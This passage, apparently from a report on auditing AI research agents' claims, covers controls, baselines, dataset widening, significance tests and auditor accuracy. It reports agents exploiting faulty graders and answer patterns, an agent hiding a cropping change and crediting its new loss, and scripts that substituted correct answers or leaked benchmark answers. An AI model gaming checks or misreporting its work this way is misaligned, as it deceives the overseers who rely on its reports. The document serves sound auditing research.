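Sometimes an auditor cannot easily remove an ingredient because the agent has changed many things at once. The one-rule test in *The Resolution Hypothesis* instead adds the most suspicious rule to the original agent. Zeng, Lan and colleagues wrote each rule before running its test and did not revise it afterwards.

On AIME 2025, a set of 30 mathematics problems, the grading software accepted only a bare integer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.5% with its original instructions and 51.0% with the evolved ones. Adding one rule about answer format to the original instructions raised the score to 69.3%. With a grader that recognised correct answers in other formats, the original instructions scored 80.3% and the evolved ones 82.8%. Most of the evolved instructions' gain under the faulty grader therefore came from getting the model to write answers in the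 format it accepted.

The one-rule test can also give misleading results:

- LiveMathematicianBench is a multiple-choice test in which some questions include an option saying that a stronger result can be proved. That option is correct whenever it appears. The evolved instructions exploited this and gained 27 to 37 points, but a single rule telling the models to choose that option recovered at most about half of the gain, because the models often ignored it. Judging by the one-rule test alone, much of the gain would look genuine. On questions without the option, it disappeared.
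- HoVer tests whether an agent can find the articles needed to check a claim. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one rule recovered 91% of a 13-point gain. But the rule told the agent to search for articles that it had not yet found, which is a real improvement in how it does the task.

The share of a gain that one rule recovers therefore mainly shows how simple the cause is. To find out whether the gain was legitimate, Zeng, Lan and colleagues had to look at what the rule did and repair the grader where they found a fault.

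### Choosing the tests automatically

The form of the task determines many of the tests.

| Task | Trivial baselines | Null controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Most popular items, nearest neighbours, a linear model | Swap extra item information between items |
| Classification | Most common class, a linear classifier | Shuffle the training labels |
| Forecasting | Last value, value one cycle earlier, a linear model | Shuffle the past values, remove the credited component |
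| Gene changes | No change, average response, sum of single effects | Replace pretrained gene descriptions with random ones |
| Self-training | The original model | Evaluate the original model again |
| Evolved instructions | The original agent plus one formatting rule | Evaluate the original agent again |
| Image retrieval | The pretrained network without further training | Put the old loss into the new code |

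Software can choose the simplest baselines from the type of output, such as always predicting the most common class for a classifier. It can also pick stronger methods from a catalogue. *TSFLab* (2026) describes a workbench for forecasting research whose catalogue records which kinds of data each method suits and whether its implementation passed a check. *GenAutoML* (2026) puts a linear baseline through the same optimisation process as the forecasting models its agents design, so the baseline is tuned in the same way. An auditor could reuse both ideas.

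Many null controls, such as shuffling labels and re-evaluating an unchanged model, are also mechanical. Putting an old component back is easy if the agent's code has a separate switch for each new one. A laboratory could require these switches before accepting the claim.

Choosing other baselines requires knowledge of the field. The additive baseline for gene pairs follows from what biologists mean by an interaction, and software that checked only the data format would probably miss it. The random-walk recommenders came from papers that few people in the field seemed to know, according to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues. A language model may suggest such methods, but somebody should check its suggestions against published comparisons.

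A control's result also depends on the dataset. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues shuffled past exchange rates, FEDformer's error changed by only 0.09%, whereas shuffling the electricity-transformer data raised it by 73%. Someone who tested only exchange rates could have concluded that the model never uses the order of its input. It is therefore worth running a control on at least one dataset where the removed ingredient should matter, and checking that the test can detect a known effect.

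### The invented claim with the new loss switched off

The trivial baseline for the invented claim is the pretrained network with no further training. It scores far below 63.0, so the task needs some kind of further training.

For the null control, the auditor puts the old loss, with its retuned settings, into the agent's code and changes nothing else. Three runs take 6 H100-hours and average 65.2. The same code averaged 65.6 with the new loss, so the new loss adds only 0.4 points.

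The old loss had scored 64.1 in the baseline code, so something else in the agent's code adds 1.1 points. The auditor had set the same cropping for both losses in the configuration file, but the agent's training script ignores that setting and crops the images in a more elaborate way. The agent never mentioned this. Cropping also went undisclosed in some of the metric-learning papers. When the auditor restores the ordinary cropping and keeps the old loss, the score returns to 64.1, which confirms that the cropping caused the gain.

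The 0.4 points may be noise. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.35, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.29. The old loss might also do slightly better if the auditor retuned it for the new cropping. The cropping is a useful discovery for anyone who uses the agent's code, but the agent credited the gain to the new loss.

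## Widening the datasets

After the null control, the new loss still led by 0.4 points on the only dataset the agent tested. An auditor can repeat the comparison on other data in four ways, each of which tests something different.

| What the auditor changes | What a failure counts against | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The split: the same data, divided differently | A gain that depended on one lucky division | Whether the gain holds on any other data |
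| The test set: new examples, collected in the same way as the old ones | A gain fitted to the old test examples | Whether the gain holds on other kinds of data |
| The dataset: other collections used for the same task | A claim about the task in general | Whether the gain holds for larger models |
| The model size or the domain | A claim that the gain carries over to larger models or other problems | Whether the original result was right |

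### New splits of the same data

Graph neural networks classify items that are linked to one another, such as papers that cite each other. By 2018, researchers had tested several of these networks on a single split of the same three citation datasets. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared four well-known designs on that split and on another split of the same size. It also averaged results over 100 random splits, with 20 training runs on each. The table shows accuracy in percent on two of the datasets.

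| Model | Cora, usual split | Cora, another split | Cora, 100 splits | PubMed, usual split | PubMed, another split | PubMed, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| GraphSAGE (max-pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |

A different model does best on PubMed each time. Over 100 splits, the first three models are within a point of each other on both datasets, so their order on the usual split was mostly luck. The larger claim still held because all three clearly beat simple methods that ignored either the links or the contents of the papers.

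Some claims mostly hold when the data is re-split. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) repeated its experiments on random splits in response to this criticism. All methods scored slightly lower, and the proposed one still generally led, though a rival scored slightly higher in some of the tests that removed links. However, according to *Graph as a feature* (2024), small differences in splits and settings still make it hard to tell whether a new design is responsible for a gain.

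Re-splitting requires no new data, but an agent producing a result may have used every image in the dataset while developing its method, and dividing the same images differently cannot undo that. Withholding part of the data from the agent from the start is safer.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, tested agents' improvements on 36 prediction tasks. The agents tried changes to the input features, the model code or the training data. The researchers then froze the best configuration of each type and scored it once on test labels never used in the search. On one group of 22 tasks, changes to the model produced an average gain of 4.1% in validation but only 0.3% on the test data. On another group, adding outside data produced a 2.2% gain in validation but a 1.9% loss on the test data. They suggest that the first gain came from choosing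 the best of many trials on small validation sets, and that the outside data in the second group differed from the test molecules. Changes to the model code did improve the second group's test results, by 4.2%.

A similar study of materials had more favourable results. On nine of ten held-out sets in *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), the change that had looked best during development was still the best of those tested. In the tenth case, the agent had reduced the error from 42.85 to 38.79 in development, but on 128 unseen materials its version had an error of 26.11, compared with 25.53 for the baseline.

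### A newly collected test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for about a decade, and many suspected that the models had become fitted to those particular images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images from the same sources, following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and scored a wide range of existing models on them.

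Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

On CIFAR-10, a one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet, it corresponded to 1.1 points. The best CIFAR-10 model led VGG, an older network, by 98.4% to 93.0% on the old test set and by 95.5% to 84.9% on the new one.

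A drop like this can come from chance, harder new images, or a model fitted to the old test images. The test sets were large enough to rule out chance. Telling the other two apart requires scores from several models. Newer models came out of longer tuning on the old images, so they should have dropped the most if fitting were the main cause, but they generally dropped less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidates.

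An auditor who collects new images should therefore look at the difference between the methods' scores. If the new loss scored 58 on fresh photographs, down from about 66, the auditor could conclude little without scoring the old loss on the same photographs. Small gains are hard to check this way. With 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images, each score had a margin of error of about one point.

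### Other datasets in the field

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on some kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and testing it on another, such as cartoons. Researchers had published dozens of specialised methods for it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with plain training, which pools the data and minimises the average error. The study used seven datasets, tried 20 configurations of each method for each test domain, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

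The table shows accuracy in percent when they chose settings without using the test domain. CORAL was the specialised method with the best average.

| Dataset | Plain training | CORAL | Range of all nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.5–52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.9–98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.7 | 76.7–78.7 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 86.0 | 82.8–86.0 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 68.6 | 65.4–69.0 |
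| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.4 | 46.1–49.3 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 41.8 | 33.7–41.8 |
| Average | 67.0 | 67.2 | 65.5–67.2 |

No method beat plain training's average by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. But on most of the datasets, some specialised method looked useful. A method called DANN beat plain training by 1.3 points on VLCS and lost to it by 2.1 on Office-Home. A paper that tested DANN only on VLCS could have reported a real improvement, and readers would probably have expected DANN to help on other datasets.

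More recent work on tabular data, such as medical or financial records, shows that the best method can also depend on dataset size. In *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, came first across 51 datasets under ordinary tuning. TabPFNv2, a pretrained network, won by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it to handle. Both results are correct, but either alone would mislead someone whose data resembled the other group.

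### Larger models and other domains

Researchers often develop methods on small models because they cost less to train, though most of the value lies in large ones. For the optimisers that Wen and colleagues retested, the best speedup over tuned AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The small-scale gain was real but did not fully carry over to larger models. An auditor needs results from at least three model sizes to detect a trend like this, because a difference between two could easily be noise.

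### Choosing the list

The auditor should fix the list of datasets before seeing any results. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows why with a deliberately worthless method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets that the researchers chose to report, but results on the full archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. Reporting more datasets only partly solves the problem. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that selection could still distort results considerably as the number grew.

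An auditor could also choose datasets that make a good method fail, so a written list benefits both sides. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for auditing agents. It registers the task, data and analysis before the run and reveals the final scores only after the agent has committed its output. Every audit that starts also counts against a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. This rule would stop an auditor from trying one list of datasets after another until the claim passed. So far the researchers have tested the protocol only on their own records, without an independent authority to hold the sealed data.

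The list of datasets should match what the claim covers, which takes judgement. Erickson and colleagues started from 1,053 datasets used in 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables derived from images, and datasets unsuited to a random split, among others. They could automate only the filters for duplicates and size. They also found that benchmarks used the same name for datasets with different preprocessing or even different prediction targets, so the list should specify exact versions.

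Some datasets cannot separate the methods. All nine methods scored within half a point of each other on Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, so adding these two makes a test look broader without giving the auditor much information. The differences can depend on the protocol, though. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz let each method choose its settings on the test domain, a method called IRM reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST, against 58.5% for plain training. Colored MNIST still matters for agents because one task in *FML-bench* (2026) is to beat plain training on it. If an agent reported a large gain there, an auditor should first check whether it had used the test domain for tuning. The auditor should also drop uninformative datasets before running the new method, since dropping them afterwards is another way to cherry-pick.

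Finally, the auditor has to decide whether to retune on each dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, while Shchur and colleagues chose settings on two datasets and used them on all eight. Keeping the settings fixed lets the auditor test whether a method works elsewhere without further tuning, while retuning is the way to find out how good it can be. For the invented claim, three runs of each loss on 12 datasets would take 144 H100-hours at 2 hours per run. Fifty tuning trials for each loss on each dataset would take another 2,400 H100-hours.

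### Claims that state no scope

One objection to widening is that a failure outside a claim's stated scope does not refute the claim. If a researcher claims that a loss improves the retrieval of bird photographs, the claim can still be true if the loss fails on cars. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who used a larger network and better training than earlier work, similarly wrote that their results did not refute that work, because some of the specialised methods might also improve with these changes.

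The objection is correct, but many claims state no scope. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) reports that the share of abstracts claiming state-of-the-art performance often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. Readers naturally take such a claim to mean the method will probably help them too. Oh considers testing on two or three datasets acceptable if the claim is worded just as modestly.

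An auditor can avoid most of the argument by asking the agent to state the scope of its claim before choosing the datasets. TabArena is a good model, with a scope limited to tables that have independent rows and 500 to 250,000 training examples. The invented claim names one dataset, so results on others cannot refute it as worded, but they can show whether the new loss is worth using for image retrieval more generally.

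### How much of this software can do

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, the most direct attempt to answer the question automatically. MechEvalAgent evaluates research on the internal workings of neural networks. One of its agents reads a project's code and findings, then checks whether the findings hold for a new model, whether they hold for new data, and whether the method works on a related task. Each check is graded pass or fail in three separate evaluations, and a project must pass all three to pass the check.

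On 30 projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people, the system agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 they had missed. When it could not run code, agreement fell to about 45%. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert reviewer, so the agreement figure is rather uncertain.

The generalisation check was sometimes shallow. For a large model, the system might test only whether the early layers played a similar role, which the experts considered too little. A pass also means that a finding held in at least one new case, but an auditor checking a claim that one method beats another would want to know how often it does.

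Software can already test a result on more datasets when somebody has prepared them. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent some datasets for developing an algorithm, then tests the algorithm on hidden ones. The system creates the code for the hidden datasets only after the agent has finished. In one experiment with four agent prompts, the prompt rated highest on the development datasets came third on the hidden ones.

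They also report signs that agents' algorithms overfit the development datasets, because the standard baseline's rating rose slightly on the hidden ones. This evidence is weak, since the confidence intervals overlap and one of the three agents also improved on the hidden datasets.

An auditor could use this design in any field that has a prepared collection of datasets. Choosing suitable datasets for an arbitrary claim is harder to automate, as the manual work behind TabArena suggests, and none of these systems attempts it.

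### Counting wins

For the invented claim, the auditor chooses 12 other image datasets in advance. It leaves out the original dataset because the agent chose it and may have tuned its ideas to that dataset. The auditor tests both losses with the same cropping, and the new loss does better on 7 of the 12.

The sign test asks how often chance alone would do this well. If neither loss is better, each dataset is like a coin toss, and the probability of at least w wins on n datasets is

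P = [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k datasets out of n. For 7 of 12, this gives (792 + 495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096, or 39%. Ten wins would give 2%, which would be fairly good evidence that the new loss tends to win. CORAL's 5 wins out of 7 against plain training give 23%.

Twelve datasets make a weak test, so seven wins do not show that the loss functions are equally good. A method with a true win rate of 70% would win on 10 or more of 12 datasets only about a quarter of the time.

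The sign test also ignores the size of each win. Suppose the differences, in points, are these:

- Wins: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.3
- Losses: 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two methods. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses. Here the ranks run from 1 for the smallest difference to 12 for the largest. The wins add up to 37 and the losses to 41, so the old loss function does slightly better by this measure.

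The new loss still leads by an average of 0.05 points, but only because of its 2.3-point win on one dataset. Without that dataset, it would trail by about 0.15 points. To check for this, Oh proposes finding the smallest share of datasets whose removal would reverse the ranking, and calls a result fragile if that share is 20% or less. Here it is one in 12, or 8%. A result is also fragile if the leader wins on 60% of the datasets or fewer, or if its average lead is at most a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences. The invented result is fragile by all three criteria.

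Many published rankings also fail these checks. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards, and the share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% for a language-model test to 75% for a forecasting benchmark. It was about 60% on the three parts of TabArena. Many of these pairs are nearly tied, so some fragility is expected. The figures show that a higher average is weak evidence of improvement, not that most claimed improvements are false.

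An auditor may also want to identify the datasets where the new loss is better. If each of 12 datasets is tested separately at the usual 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) presents methods for estimating how many wins are real and for identifying them while limiting the chance of including any false ones.

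### Related datasets

The coin-toss calculation assumes that each dataset gives independent evidence. Suppose that the 12 collections come in four groups of three, such as three sets of bird photographs from similar sources, and that a loss that wins on one set in a group always wins on the other two. The 12 results then amount to only four coin tosses. Winning on at least 10 of the 12 requires winning in all four groups, which happens by chance 6% of the time instead of 2%. At least nine wins would happen by chance 31% of the time instead of 7%.

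Real datasets are rarely that closely related, but some share source data. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, for example, are made from the same handwritten digits. Oh argues that adding related tasks does not make rankings more reliable. As evidence, Oh shows that rankings on a 57-subject exam for language models were about as fragile when the analysis included 7 subjects as when it included all 57. This support is weaker than it may appear, because all three checks use shares or ratios, which would not systematically improve with more tasks even if the tasks were independent.

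The simplest remedy is to group related datasets in advance and count each group once. In the invented claim, seven wins are unconvincing even if all 12 datasets are independent, but grouping could have mattered if the new loss had won on 10 of them.

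## Reaching a verdict and testing the auditor

The auditor must now turn its measurements on the invented claim into a verdict. A simple pass or fail would hide how a claim failed, and different failures call for different responses. Someone might want to keep the agent's code even if the agent was wrong about why it works, but would have no use for a score that nobody can reproduce.

### Five verdicts

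| Verdict | When the auditor gives it | What would earn it for a claim like the invented one |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The gain survives every control and holds wherever the claim says it does | The new loss still leads by about 3 points after equal tuning and equal cropping |
| True but narrower than stated | The method does cause a gain, but a smaller one or under fewer conditions | The agent claims an advance in image retrieval generally, and the loss helps only with birds |
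| Number reproduces, but the gain has another cause | The scores return, but the credited method accounts for little of the difference | Most of the gain remains with the old loss in the new code |
| Not reproduced | A sound rerun of the right experiment gives a clearly different number | Three runs of the agent's own code average 63.2 |
| Undecided | Files are missing, the runs are too few, or the auditor cannot get a known result to return | The agent deleted its training code |

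The scale is finer than the one in ARIS (Yang, Li and Li, 2026), an open-source system for automated research that sorts experimental claims into supported, partially supported and invalidated. "Partially supported" could describe a gain that holds only for birds or one that came mostly from cropping, and a reader would want to know which. ARIS also withholds the top verdict from any claim whose evaluation code has failed an integrity check, a rule worth copying.

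"Not reproduced" is easy to confuse with "undecided". Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how an organisation called SAI tried to check the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading conference. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and more than 80% of the paper's claims held up in only 8 of them. Some failures came from results that did not match, and others from missing files, broken software dependencies or public models that had gone offline. A missing file is a good reason to withhold trust from a claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

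AI auditors may be prone to a related mistake. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises an experiment in which research agents wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant difference as proof that no effect existed. An auditor that did the same would reject good claims because it had run too few repeats.

### The smallest difference that counts

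To avoid this, the auditor decides before the runs how small a gain would still matter, judging by what people would do with the result. For the invented claim, the auditor picks 1 point, a third of the claimed gain, because few people would retrain an image-search system for less.

The next decision is how many repeats to run. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes training both methods with the same random seed, subtracting one score from the other, and repeating this with several seeds. A sign-flip test then asks whether the differences could be luck. If the methods are equally good, each difference could just as easily have gone the other way. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random, many times, and counts how often the average ends up at least as far from zero as the real one. When all k seeds favour the new method, only 2 of the 2ᵏ possible combinations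 do so, which means the lowest possible p-value is about

p = 2 / 2ᵏ

This gives 0.25 for three seeds, 0.06 for five and 0.03 for six. Three seeds therefore cannot reach the usual 5% level, however large the gain. By this formula, reaching it takes at least six seeds, although Du suggests that the method becomes more useful from five.

In one of Du's experiments, on classifying news headlines, the new version led by 1.03 points over three seeds. The sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.24, while an ordinary t-test that ignored the pairing gave 0.003. Du considers the t-test too optimistic, but the experiments cannot show this. In the condition with no real improvement, the two versions were identical and their scores differed by exactly zero, so no test could have produced a false positive. In the other conditions, the changes may really have helped, so a low p-value there may have been correct.

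For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n ≈ 8 × (s / d)² + 2

where s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. In the invented example, single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.35, so s is about 0.5 if sharing a seed makes no difference. Detecting half a point would then take about 10 pairs, and detecting 0.2 points about 50. For a full point the formula gives only 4, but the sign-flip test still needs six. Sharing a seed reduces s when both methods do well or badly on the same seeds. The first few pairs will give some idea of whether that happens.

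A claim about several settings needs a separate test for each. The developers of min-p, the word-sampling rule that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, wrote that human raters had scored it consistently higher "across all settings". They supported this with one test on the pooled data. Schaeffer (2026) tested the 12 comparisons separately and found min-p significantly ahead in 5, or in only 1 after correcting for the number of tests. Even without the correction, 5 of 12 is too few to support a claim about all settings. The correction matters more for identifying the particular settings where min-p is better.

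When a language model scores a benchmark's answers, the scoring adds error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used three models from different companies to judge whether AI reviewers had spotted particular errors, and the three disagreed in 6.5% of 4,084 cases. With that much disagreement on a benchmark, the choice of judge could easily move a score by a point or so. Scoring the same saved answers several times shows how much of the variation is random. But if the judge favours one method's style, repeats will not help, and the auditor needs a second judge from another model family or a sample of answers graded by people. A null control for the judge also takes little effort. In the experiment Maier describes, all 21 text-only judges tested failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled.

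### The verdict on the invented claim

The 3.0 points divide as follows.

| Source of the gain | Points | How the auditor found it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best run | 0.4 | Rerunning the agent's code |
| 50 tuning trials against 5 | 1.1 | Retuning the old loss |
| Undisclosed cropping | 1.1 | Putting the old loss into the new code |
| The new loss | 0.4 | Comparing the two losses in the same code |

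The verdict is that the number reproduces but the gain has another cause. The reruns averaged 65.6, which is close enough to 66.0. The 95% interval for the loss's own contribution runs from about −0.2 to 1.0 points. That rules out anything near 3.0 and just about rules out the 1 point that the auditor decided would matter, but it doesn't show whether the loss helps at all. To have a good chance of detecting a real effect of 0.4 points, the auditor would need about 15 pairs of runs.

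The last two rows are a little less certain than they look because the auditor never ran the new loss with ordinary cropping. If the loss and the cropping interact, the split between them could change.

On the other 12 datasets, which the claim did not cover, the new loss showed no dependable advantage. A useful report would include all of this in a few sentences:

> The reported score is reproducible. Most of the 3.0-point gain came from extra tuning and a change in image cropping. The new loss itself changes the score by between −0.2 and +1.0 points on this dataset and shows no reliable advantage on 12 others.

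### How many errors automated auditors find

Readers of this verdict would want to know how often the auditor is wrong. The usual test is to give an auditor papers with known errors and count how many it finds.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 published papers, all acknowledged by the papers' authors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found just 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. It found different errors on different attempts, so four attempts together caught about twice as many as one. SPOT is limited evidence about the kind of audit described here, because it excludes errors that a reader could find only with outside data or code, and just 2 of the 91 errors concerned the setup of an experiment.

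Newer models do far better on a similar test. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark of errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The 99% figure is for papers with a single error, and the detection rate falls when a paper contains several, as most flawed papers by agents probably do. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which papers a person should check.

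Zubeldia and colleagues inserted 180 errors into copies of 15 recent preprints, some of them machine-learning papers. The errors included wrong signs in equations, percentages that added up to more than 100, and citations that reported the opposite of what the cited work had found. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions detected 81.1% of them. Claude Code found 34.4% when told in one sentence to write a referee report and 73.3% when given detailed instructions, using the same model and tools both times. An auditor's accuracy figure therefore applies to one model with one set of instructions, and a laboratory that changes either should test again.

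They also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions raised 69 flags, of which 9 (13%) were clearly false. Those false flags could affect more than half of the 15 papers. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 67% of them were false on these papers.

Detection also depends on what the auditor can see. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves a structured record of every step. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an auditing agent to find the altered ones. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of altered claims found with the share of accusations that were right, and is 1 for a perfect auditor. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with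 the full record. With only the report, it scored 0.268, which is lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by accusing every claim.

The researchers also tested human reviewers, though with only four in each group. Reviewers who had an hour with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Those who could also question an auditing agent about the full record found 3.5. Of the 33 problems the second group reported, 19 did not match a planted error, and it is unclear how many of those were real.

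These tests mostly involve contradictions, either within a paper or between a paper and its records. The uneven tuning in the invented claim, 50 trials against 5, involves no such contradiction. Zubeldia and colleagues left out inadequate experiments and missing controls because no clear answer key exists for them. The human checks of AuditOwl, in which reviewers judged few findings wrong, also covered mismatches between papers and code. No published test seems to measure how often an automated auditor correctly attributes a gain to uneven tuning. A laboratory could build one by undertuning the baseline for a method known to work by a set amount, then checking whether the auditor recovers the true gain.

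### Turning criticisms into code

The 936 agents in Maier's account come from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv. Human operators at 35 laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and topics, and the agents did the research and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which let the researchers compare referees who only read a manuscript with checks that ran its code.

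The referees who only read the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. This happened because the corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees could not tell an admitted weakness from a hidden one. Their objections were therefore very weak evidence that a draft had an uncorrected flaw.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the agents had deposited.

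| Referee's rating of the criticism | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' ratings carried some information, but half of the major criticisms did not overturn the headline conclusion and a fifth of the minor ones did. The 49% is not the share of major criticisms that were correct, because a criticism can correctly identify a flaw that doesn't change the conclusion. The guest editor could presumably test only criticisms that were checkable against the deposited data, so the rates may not apply to others.

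This is a strong reason for an auditor to treat a written criticism as a hypothesis to test. For example, the auditor can test "the baseline looks undertuned" by running 45 more trials of the old loss, and "the cropping may differ" by doing a run with the cropping restored.

Reading the code also exposed problems, without any new experiments. When the referees stopped for lack of credit, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious gap between code and claim in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and found leaked benchmark answers. With the leaked answers removed, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

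### Conflicting verdicts on the same papers

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face began a public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML 2026 with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part over 19 days and submitted 6,816 logbooks, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 separate claims. An automated judge gave the verdicts.

- At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers reproduced in full.
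- At least one claim was false or disputed in 23% of the papers.
- Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

The 242 papers are 11% of the total, but only papers tried by at least two teams can have a conflict, so the conflict rate among those papers must be at least 11%. Some of the disagreement probably came from teams running different versions of an experiment. Many inconclusive results came from small-scale tests or missing files.

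Human checking confirmed some of the claimed falsifications, but others turned out to be wrong. Among the confirmed cases, one paper had a flawed theorem about robustness, and another's code used a different loss from the one in its theory. After the organisers contacted them, authors confirmed several findings and began corrections.

The 23% is also hard to interpret because small error rates add up quickly when an auditor checks many claims. The papers averaged about 16 claims each. If every claim were true and the process wrongly rejected just 1.6% of them, about 23% of papers would still have at least one claim marked false. The confirmed errors show that wrong rejections are not the whole explanation.

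### When a third of accusations are wrong

The same problem affects a laboratory that audits all of its agents' claims. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 claims are bad, and that the auditor catches 90% of the bad ones but also flags 10% of the good ones as bad. It then flags 180 bad claims and 80 good ones, so 31% of the 260 flagged claims are good.

The share of wrong accusations depends heavily on how many claims are bad to begin with.

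| Bad claims | Rightly accused | Wrongly accused | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |

An auditor can therefore look better in a test than it will in use. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, half of the claims were bad, as in the first row of the table. As research agents improve, a smaller share of their claims will be bad, as in the lower rows, and an auditor with the same accuracy will be wrong in a growing share of its accusations.

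Having a second auditor recheck the 260 accused claims can reduce wrong accusations. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms the accusations against 162 bad claims and only 8 good ones. The share of wrong accusations falls from 31% to 5%, but 18 more bad claims get through. If the second auditor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it confirms all 260 accusations, and 31% are still wrong.

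### What makes an auditor independent

Simply using a separate program is not enough to make an audit independent.

| Kind of independence | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | The auditor runs on a model from a different developer | Producer and auditor overlook the same flaw |
| Access | The auditor reads the original files, and the producer cannot change them | The auditor judges the producer's account of the work |
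| Data | The auditor has test data that the producer has never seen | A gain fitted to the old test data survives |
| Incentives | The auditor gains nothing from one verdict over another | The auditor leans towards the verdict that pays |

ARIS provides the first kind by default, typically by having a Claude model do the research and a GPT model review it, or the other way round. It also partly provides the second. The research agent tells the reviewer only where the files are and what the review is for, since a summary would pass on the agent's own view of the work. For the final check of a paper's numbers, ARIS starts a new reviewer with no memory of earlier rounds. A similar system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a reviewer from another model family rerun the study from its records.

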